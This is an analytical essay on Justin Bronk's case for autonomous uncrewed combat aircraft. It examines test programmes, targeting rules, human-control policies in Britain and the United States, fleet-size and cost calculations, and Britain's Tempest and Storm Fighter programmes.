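The X-45A tests are the best support for Bronk's view. In February 2005, two X-45As found two unexpected simulated threats, planned their attacks and jointly "destroyed" them, according to the Air Force Test Center's *February 4, 2005* (2021). On a later flight, an X-45A rerouted itself around simulated missile sites before attacking its target, and Boeing (2005) described the aircraft as "always managed by the pilot-operator". An X-45A had already hit a ground target with an inert guided bomb in April 2004, according to the National Museum of the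 U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS*. The museum also confirms that the operator checked the software's plan before the attack in the 2005 SEAD test.

So by 2005 software could plan a SEAD attack, divide the work between two aircraft and change the plan when a threat appeared. No dogfighting agent has flown as much of a mission. But the missile sites were simulated, which removed most of the difficulty of identifying them, and none of these accounts mentions jamming. A person also stayed in contact with the aircraft, which Bronk thinks an air force cannot count on.

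The X-47B is weaker evidence for his point. According to NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, the Navy launched one from an aircraft carrier and landed it back aboard in 2013. In April 2015 an X-47B took on more than 4,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker in the first aerial refuelling of an uncrewed aircraft, which NAVAIR's *Fueled in flight* called the programme's final test objective. Both trials required demanding automatic flying, and a UCAV that can refuel in the air can reach more distant targets. But the Center for the Study of the Drone describes the trials as covering shipboard and "non-combat" operations, so they did not test whether the aircraft could find or attack anything.

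Bronk's statement about the GJ-11 came more than two years before official confirmation. The Chinese air force revealed in November 2025 that the aircraft had entered service, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026). TWZ's *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows* said satellite images published a month earlier had shown it in "at least a semi-operational state". In November 2026 state television reported that operators had hit the target with their first shot on the aircraft's first live-fire strike.

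According to the same broadcast, those operators train in a command cabin, usually for more than six hours at a time, and control the entire flight from it. A transport aircraft can carry the cabin to the front line, which would shorten the control link, although China has not said that this is the purpose. Wei, in *PLA shows first footage of Chinese GJ-11 drone working with crewed J-20*, reported that the Chinese air force has also shown the GJ-11 flying with and linked to a crewed J-20 fighter. Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, adds the J-16 to its crewed partners. What China has published about the GJ-11 shows that a major air force thinks stealthy UCAVs are worth having, but it is evidence for human control at least as much as for mission autonomy. China may have more autonomous modes that it keeps secret.

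### Weapons that already choose their targets

Bronk expected legal and ethical objections and answered them by pointing to weapons already in service. Anti-ship missiles, loitering munitions and advanced cruise missiles can select and engage targets automatically. He argued that the commander has a legal duty to use such a weapon only in a mode suited to the situation, and that the same duty would apply to a UCAV.

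His clearest example is Brimstone, the missile that searches an assigned area for vehicles. He told The Telegraph that the missiles also communicate with each other to avoid attacking the same target twice. A loitering munition such as Israel's Harpy is closer to SEAD. It homes in on radar transmissions, and if the radar goes silent it circles and waits.

These weapons show that letting a machine pick the individual target is not new, but they are less useful for deciding how much freedom to give it. Whoever fires a Brimstone chooses a small area and knows roughly what is in it at that moment. The X-45As' practice area covered 1,800 square miles. A UCAV could spend hours over a region that size while refugees, ambulances and friendly troops moved through it, so the commander's judgement at take-off would become less and less reliable. Bronk and Watling accept part of this. They class anti-tank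 mines, radar-homing missiles and Brimstone as autonomous weapons in principle, but concede that a drone's ability to fly long distances in different directions raises safety problems that are easier to manage with older weapons.

Bronk also offered a rule for when a UCAV could shoot. It could engage any hostile fire-control radar, fighter or surface-to-air missile that was "locking up" the aircraft, "without fear that it might be civilian". Locking on means tracking one aircraft continuously in order to aim a weapon at it. Air traffic control and weather radars don't do this, so the rule is a sound way to tell military radars from civilian ones.

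Decoys are a bigger problem. A cheap transmitter that imitates a fire-control radar could draw a UCAV's missiles, and an unscrupulous enemy could put it on the roof of a block of flats. The transmitter would be a military object, but an attack could still kill the people living below, and the law of war requires an attacker to weigh that. A radar signal gives the UCAV no information about who is nearby. Cameras might provide it, but Bronk and Watling warn that image recognition without human oversight or outside data is also vulnerable to decoys and camouflage.

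Friendly radars are harder still, because Bronk's rule refers to a "hostile" radar and so assumes that the radar's owner is already known. In Ukraine both armies use Soviet-designed S-300 and Buk missile systems, so the type of radar doesn't identify its owner. Pilots also misidentify radars. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American F-16 fired a radar-homing missile at an American Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. A UCAV could carry a map of friendly batteries, but batteries move, and it couldn't receive a new map if it had lost its link.

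The rule also leaves out much of the SEAD mission. A battery that keeps its radar off never locks on to anything, so the UCAV could not attack it under this rule. That may be good enough if the aim is only to keep the radar off while other aircraft pass. To destroy the battery, the UCAV would have to identify the launcher without radar emissions, which means relying on cameras that decoys can fool.

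### Swarms, and what autonomy costs

Several aircraft working together might make up for the weaknesses of one. Bronk and Watling define a swarm as four or more drones that exchange data and coordinate their behaviour in flight. The drones in civilian light shows don't qualify, since a single ground station tracks and commands them all. In a war, the enemy would jam that station's signals or strike it. Drones in a military swarm therefore need their own sensors, powerful computers and fast data links that resist jamming.

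Bronk and Watling argue that much of this is old technology that doesn't depend on advances in AI. They object that every addition raises the price of each drone, so an army can afford fewer of them, and they doubt that swarms would be economical beyond the opening night of a campaign. The main benefit would be to overwhelm air defences from several directions at once. Russia already does this to fixed sites with Shahed-136 drones, by timing launches and planning routes so that the drones arrive together. Swarming also leaves the communication problem partly unsolved, because the drones have to communicate with each other.

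Bronk and Watling estimate that a force must update its drones' software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks as the enemy learns to counter them. Each update to a UCAV that chooses targets could change what it attacks, so it would need retesting.

### British and American rules

British policy does not rule out the kind of aircraft Bronk wants. The Royal Air Force's *Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (2024) calls for uncrewed aircraft that carry out assigned tasks "without continuous human control" and recognise targets automatically, and lists SEAD among their uses. It distinguishes a "highly autonomous" system, which makes its own decisions in conditions that an operator has specified, from a "fully autonomous" system, which makes them in all conditions without supervision. Bronk's UCAV fits the "highly autonomous" category. The strategy does not say whether such an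 aircraft may decide to fire, and its foreword treats the legal and ethical debate as unresolved.

The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. That involvement could be live supervision or limits set in advance, so a UCAV restricted to certain targets, places and times might comply even with its link cut.

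The 2023 version of the Pentagon's general directive on autonomous weapons was similarly flexible, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US Air Force's rule for its collaborative combat aircraft is stricter, since only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. If one of these aircraft lost contact, it could presumably finish an attack its operator had already ordered, but it could not start another.

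In *Beyond the buzzwords*, Joyce (2025), a member of the Australian Defence Force, found the same limit in current American, Australian and Turkish designs, none of which could make lethal decisions independently. Joyce expected fully autonomous combat aircraft in the 2040s, partly because self-driving cars took 43 years to go from a Japanese laboratory to a taxi service in Arizona. That comparison is a weak basis for a date. Bronk's UCAV would also need much less than full autonomy, since people would still choose its mission, area and permitted targets.

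Bronk and Watling argue that promises to keep a "human in the loop" severely limit what drones can do, especially when they are written into a treaty or law rather than a policy that a government can adapt in wartime. But a government that loosened its policy on the first day of a war would still lack software tested under the new rules. If Britain or the United States wants the option of using UCAVs that choose their own targets, it will have to develop and test them in peacetime. Bronk wrote that developing such aircraft openly would take a political decision, which a government would have to justify to the public.

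## Fleet costs and the future of human pilots

Bronk's case for UCAVs depends at least as much on cost as on tactics. He doubts that Britain will pay for a piloted fighter as good as the one it wants, and he thinks a larger share of the aircraft in an uncrewed fleet would serve at the front line.

### From an optional pilot to no pilot

Britain launched Tempest in July 2018 as an "optionally manned" fighter, able to fly with or without a pilot. In a commentary for RUSI, Bronk objected that this would lose most of the benefits of removing the crew. Such a jet has to carry a cockpit, controls and life support even when it flies without a pilot, and its canopy limits how stealthy it can be. Its pilots also need expensive peacetime flying, and its designers still have to make it capable of fighting without them.

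That November, Bronk (2018) proposed a mixed force in *Next Generation Combat Aircraft*. European countries would build a piloted fighter with stealth and sensors comparable to the F-35's, and small batches of UCAVs that engineers would keep redesigning as threats changed. In a major war, the UCAVs would take the heaviest losses.

He went further in July 2020 with RUSI's *Combat Air Choices for the UK Government*, a paper for officials preparing a defence review. SDQuebec's *Can The UK Afford To Develop Its Tempest Optionally-Manned Stealth Fighter?* (2020), a repost of a Forbes article, gives his main figures. He estimated that an optionally piloted Tempest would probably cost at least £25 billion to develop, and saw "no headroom" for it in the £18 billion set aside for combat aircraft over the next decade. He thought it would be much more affordable as a UCAV.

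Bronk believed that only Tempest could keep Britain able to design and build its own combat aircraft. But he acknowledged that an air force would buy UCAVs in small numbers, which would greatly reduce the manufacturers' profits.

By 2023 Tempest had become part of the Global Combat Air Programme with Japan and Italy. Bronk wrote that ministers should find tens of billions of pounds in new money for the fighter, build a smaller UCAV fleet instead, or cancel the programme.

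### Keeping 24 aircraft ready

In his 2023 commentary for RUSI, Bronk explains why he expects a UCAV fleet to be smaller than a piloted one. An air force has to buy three to four piloted jets for every one it can keep ready over the long term. Some jets belong to a conversion unit, where pilots learn to fly the type, and the others to squadrons that take turns to train, deploy and rest. Training takes up most of a fast-jet fleet's flying hours. Software does not need to practise or rest, so almost every UCAV could in theory be available for front-line duty.

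On Bronk's ratio, an air force that wants 24 aircraft ready needs 72 to 96 piloted jets, but little more than 24 UCAVs. How much more depends on maintenance and losses. If $R$ is the number of aircraft it wants ready, $L$ the number it expects to lose before replacements arrive, and $a$ the share that is fit to fly at any time, it needs

$$N = \frac{R + L}{a}$$

Suppose mechanics are working on a fifth of the fleet at any moment, so $a$ is 0.8. With no losses, the air force needs 30 UCAVs. If it sends all 24 ready aircraft on each of ten missions and loses 5% of them every time, it loses 12 and needs 45. At a 10% loss rate, it needs 60. These rates are invented, but they show that the argument can hold even with quite heavy losses.

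These figures also slightly overstate the UCAVs' advantage. A piloted force has 48 to 72 jets away from the front line and can use some of them to replace losses, although taking jets from the conversion unit slows the supply of new pilots. A UCAV force with every aircraft at the front has no such reserve unless the air force buys extra aircraft. In 2018, Bronk proposed building more UCAVs in a crisis, which he thought more feasible than replacing jets and their pilots, though still "expensive and industrially challenging".

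Some evidence suggests that uncrewed fleets are easier to keep ready. A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, pointed to the low cost and high readiness of the US Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft, SDQuebec reported. Those aircraft included the Reaper and Global Hawk, which are not stealthy combat jets, so their record is a weak guide to a UCAV's cost and readiness. The first American CCAs also still need runways, fuel, parking and maintenance, according to The Strategist's *The big question over fighter-like drones*, which compares their size to that of the Folland Gnat, a small British fighter of the 1950s.

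The need for people to practise with the aircraft is a more serious problem. Bronk allows for UCAVs to fly in large exercises and on occasional test flights, which may be enough for an aircraft that attacks radars by itself. But a pilot who leads uncrewed wingmen into combat has to know how they will behave, and ground crews have to practise arming and repairing them. Simulators can provide some of this practice, but every live training flight adds wear and takes an aircraft away from the front line. The savings should therefore be larger for the independent UCAVs Bronk proposed than for wingmen.

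Simulators could also shrink the piloted fleet. In *Combat Air Power 2021*, Bronk (2021) reported that the RAF intended to do most of its training for Tempest and the F-35 in synthetic environments. If that works, the RAF may need fewer than three jets for each one it keeps ready.

### Typhoon and Taranis

To show what a fighter costs, Bronk took the National Audit Office's 2011 estimate of £22.95 billion for developing, buying and upgrading Britain's Typhoons and adjusted it for inflation to about £34.5 billion in 2022–23 prices. He noted that the entire programme for Taranis, BAE Systems' stealthy UCAV demonstrator, had cost £185 million.

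Typhoon cost Britain about 187 times as much as Taranis, but that money bought a fleet. Britain bought 160 Typhoons at an average of £216 million each, more than the cost of the whole Taranis project. The RAF could send Typhoon to war, while Taranis was a test aircraft, and its engineers never tried out its weapons bays.

Comparing only development costs is fairer. Bronk put Britain's share of Typhoon's development cost at £11.1 billion in 2022–23 prices, 60 times the cost of Taranis. Even this comparison favours the UCAV, because Typhoon's developers had to produce an aircraft fit for service, while Taranis was a demonstrator. Bronk also gave no inflation adjustment for Taranis. He offered it only as a possible starting point, and his commentary doesn't give a price for a finished UCAV fleet.

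Development costs much the same however many aircraft are built, so a smaller fleet raises the price of each one. If a UCAV cost £5 billion to develop, that would add £31 million to the price of each aircraft in a fleet of 160 and £111 million in a fleet of 45. The smaller fleet could still cost less in total. Bronk hoped to keep development costs down with short programmes and small batches, and to share them with other countries.

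His warning about the fighter's budget does not depend on any of this. He calculated that Britain and Japan would each pay about £40 billion if the new aircraft cost as much as Typhoon. The Ministry of Defence's published estimate for the programme up to 2070 was £10.69 billion.

### Why he doubts cheap mass

In 2021 General Sir Nick Carter, then head of Britain's armed forces, suggested that by 2030 a formation of eight Typhoons might become two Typhoons, ten Mosquitoes and 100 small swarming drones, Airforce Technology reported. The Mosquito was to be a British loyal wingman. Bronk cited the forecast that year in an essay on what he called the myth of cheap mass, published in a book he edited with Watling. According to RUSI's *Recording* of the book's launch, the book argues that no munition can combine hypersonic speed and smart guidance with a price low enough for armed forces to buy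 it in bulk.

Aircraft designers face a similar choice, because a drone that can carry a useful weapon deep into defended airspace needs range, speed and some way to survive, all of which raise its price. In RUSI's *Order Missiles and Bombs to Increase European Combat Air Mass, Not Drones* (2026), Bronk illustrated the problem with figures from Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine each launch waves of 250 to 500 one-way attack drones a night. The simplest cost about $25,000 each, while those with jet engines or electronic-warfare equipment can cost well over $150,000. A wave of 500 can easily cost more than $35 million, as much as a salvo of advanced cruise missiles with far better warheads. Defenders shoot down most of the drones, and each wave takes thousands of people to prepare and launch.

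One-way drones are an imperfect comparison for CCAs, which land and fly again. A $20 million aircraft with a 5% chance of being lost on each mission costs an average of $1 million per mission in lost airframes, rising to $4 million if the chance is 20%. Whether such an aircraft is cheap therefore depends on the defences it meets, and Bronk thinks Russia's are improving through nightly practice against Ukrainian drones.

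Manufacturers may be able to build CCAs quickly. In 2026, Aerospace America reported on an American production line able to build 150 a year, almost as many aircraft as Britain's entire Typhoon order. However, an opinion article in Aviation Week predicted that CCAs would be neither cheap nor easy to mass-produce. Even if factories have the capacity, governments still have to pay for the aircraft and the missiles they carry.

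In 2026, Bronk advised buying the missiles and bombs first. Britain had just approved buying an American glide bomb, the GBU-53/B, for its F-35Bs. He wrote that this would raise the number of useful weapons each jet could carry against serious ground-based defences from zero to eight. Norway's order for 580 of the bombs cost up to $293 million, including training and support. Those bombs would load an F-35B 72 times, at about $4 million a load.

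### How far his view has changed

Bronk has changed his priorities and, on one point, his view of the problem. In 2018 he worried that European air forces had too few aircraft to absorb losses, and he proposed UCAVs as part of the solution. In 2026 he wrote that they already had well over a thousand modern combat aircraft and would run out of suitable weapons "long before they run short of aircraft or pilots". UCAVs and CCAs would not fix the weapons shortage, and could make it worse by taking money from weapons.

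Bronk has not withdrawn his argument about fleet costs. In 2026 he wrote that uncrewed aircraft might in time provide more launchers and sensors in a "theoretically cheaper fleet". His earlier papers mostly concern what should replace Typhoon around 2040, while the 2026 article is about a possible war with Russia in the next few years, so the two recommendations are compatible. He complained about weapon stocks in 2023 and discussed them again, along with the complexities of combining crewed and uncrewed aircraft, in Defence iQ's *Exclusive Interview With Justin Bronk on the Future of Fighter Aircraft*, recorded before a 2025 conference. In The Telegraph's *Why Britain's F-35s could be consigned to the scrap heap*, he said that once Britain had 74 F-35s he would put any extra money into weapons, maintenance and spares.

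### What he leaves to pilots

In 2023 Bronk still expected Britain to need a new piloted fighter for air policing, including quick reaction alert, in which crews stand ready to take off within minutes to intercept and identify unknown aircraft. He wrote that highly automated UCAVs "may still be technically and politically unsuitable for these sensitive tasks".

An airliner with a broken radio can look much like a hijacked one on radar. A pilot can fly alongside, look through the windows and signal to the crew. A wrong decision to shoot could kill hundreds of civilians in peacetime. In 2018 Bronk argued that automation could not reproduce a pilot's higher judgement in politically sensitive work. For the same reason, he wanted pilots for shows of presence and for wars that a government could choose to stay out of.

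The technical part of his reason is weaker here than in a major war. UCAVs have to work without a control link because Russia could jam it, but an enemy is much less likely to jam a link over Britain in peacetime. A person on the ground could watch the airliner through the UCAV's cameras and make the decision. The political part is harder to answer, since a government would have to explain why it had sent an armed aircraft with nobody aboard to fly beside a full airliner.

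Keeping these missions for pilots reduces the savings. If 12 of the 24 ready aircraft have to be piloted, Bronk's ratio requires 36 to 48 fighters. The other 12 would require about 15 UCAVs, if four-fifths of them were fit to fly. The total of 51 to 63 aircraft is well below the 72 to 96 needed if all 24 were piloted, but the air force still has to pay for a conversion unit and regular training flights. To avoid developing a new fighter for these missions, Bronk suggested buying more F-35s or a later American design, or joining a European project.

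Others want pilots to keep a much larger role. Moscioni (2025), in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, argues that uncrewed aircraft will assist fighter pilots and recommends that the United States support crewed aircraft until the end of the century. That is a very long forecast for a technology that has changed so much since 2020. The US Air Force's CCA programme also puts pilots in charge. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* calls them "quarterbacks" who set the missions that the software carries out.

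In a note to his 2021 essay, Bronk identified a weakness in this plan. Developers of driverless cars had found it easier to program safe, predictable behaviour among automated vehicles than between automated vehicles and human drivers, and he thought loyal wingmen raised a similar problem. Two uncrewed aircraft can exchange their planned routes, but a wingman has to predict when its human leader is about to turn. The American approach avoids some of this problem by having people give broad orders. A 2026 briefing by AFLCMC, the US Air Force's acquisition centre, describes CCAs as "battle managed" in teams and "not flown". A wingman close to a crewed fighter still has to stay out of its way when the pilot manoeuvres unexpectedly.

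Predictions that piloted fighters will soon disappear have a poor record so far. In 2015 Ray Mabus, then US Navy Secretary, said the F-35 would almost certainly be the last piloted strike fighter his service bought, yet the Navy later began work on another fighter, the F/A-XX. Elon Musk called crewed fighters obsolete in 2024. Bronk was more cautious that December, telling the Financial Times (*Musk's attack on F-35s fuels debate over expensive fighter jets*, 2024) that all three major Western programmes were still debating, to varying degrees, whether their central fighter should have a pilot. He said a later start would leave more time for autonomous technology to progress.

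### Britain's choices in 2026

Britain has kept a pilot in the Tempest fighter and added uncrewed wingmen. UK Defence Journal reported that Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, named the new CCA programme Storm Fighter in July 2026. Its aircraft will fly beside Typhoons, F-35s and eventually Tempests, and Pollard described them as both "guardian angel and an attack dog". According to Axios' *British robo-wingmen are "very much today's business"* (2026), Britain is assigning spying, jamming and bombing to a growing range of uncrewed aircraft.

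Later that month, BAE Systems unveiled its own uncrewed fighter, Brontanax (Young, 2026, *UK's BAE enters uncrewed fighter competition with 'Brontanax'*). BAE paid for the aircraft and expects it to give the RAF its first operational experience with CCAs, according to Aviation Week's *Brontanax Is Leading UK RAF Toward Autonomous Air Combat*. TWZ reported that the company had built the prototype in secret at Warton, Lancashire, and was preparing it for ground tests. The aircraft might join a NATO exercise as early as 2027. BAE is also studying how a Typhoon pilot could control such aircraft.

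This resembles the mixed force Bronk proposed in 2018 more than the UCAV he suggested in place of Tempest in 2020. It also gives up much of the saving he hoped for, because wingmen add to the cost of the fleet unless the RAF buys fewer piloted jets, whereas a UCAV that replaces a fighter eliminates the cost of that fighter's training flights. In 2021 the RAF was aiming for a combat fleet up to 80% uncrewed by 2040. It could reach that share by cutting the number of fighters or by adding four wingmen for every fighter it already has, which would be expensive.

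In 2022 Britain also cancelled Mosquito, the wingman programme in Carter's forecast, before its prototype had flown. Thomas (2026) compared the new programme with it in *Will Storm Fighter suffer the same fate as Mosquito?*
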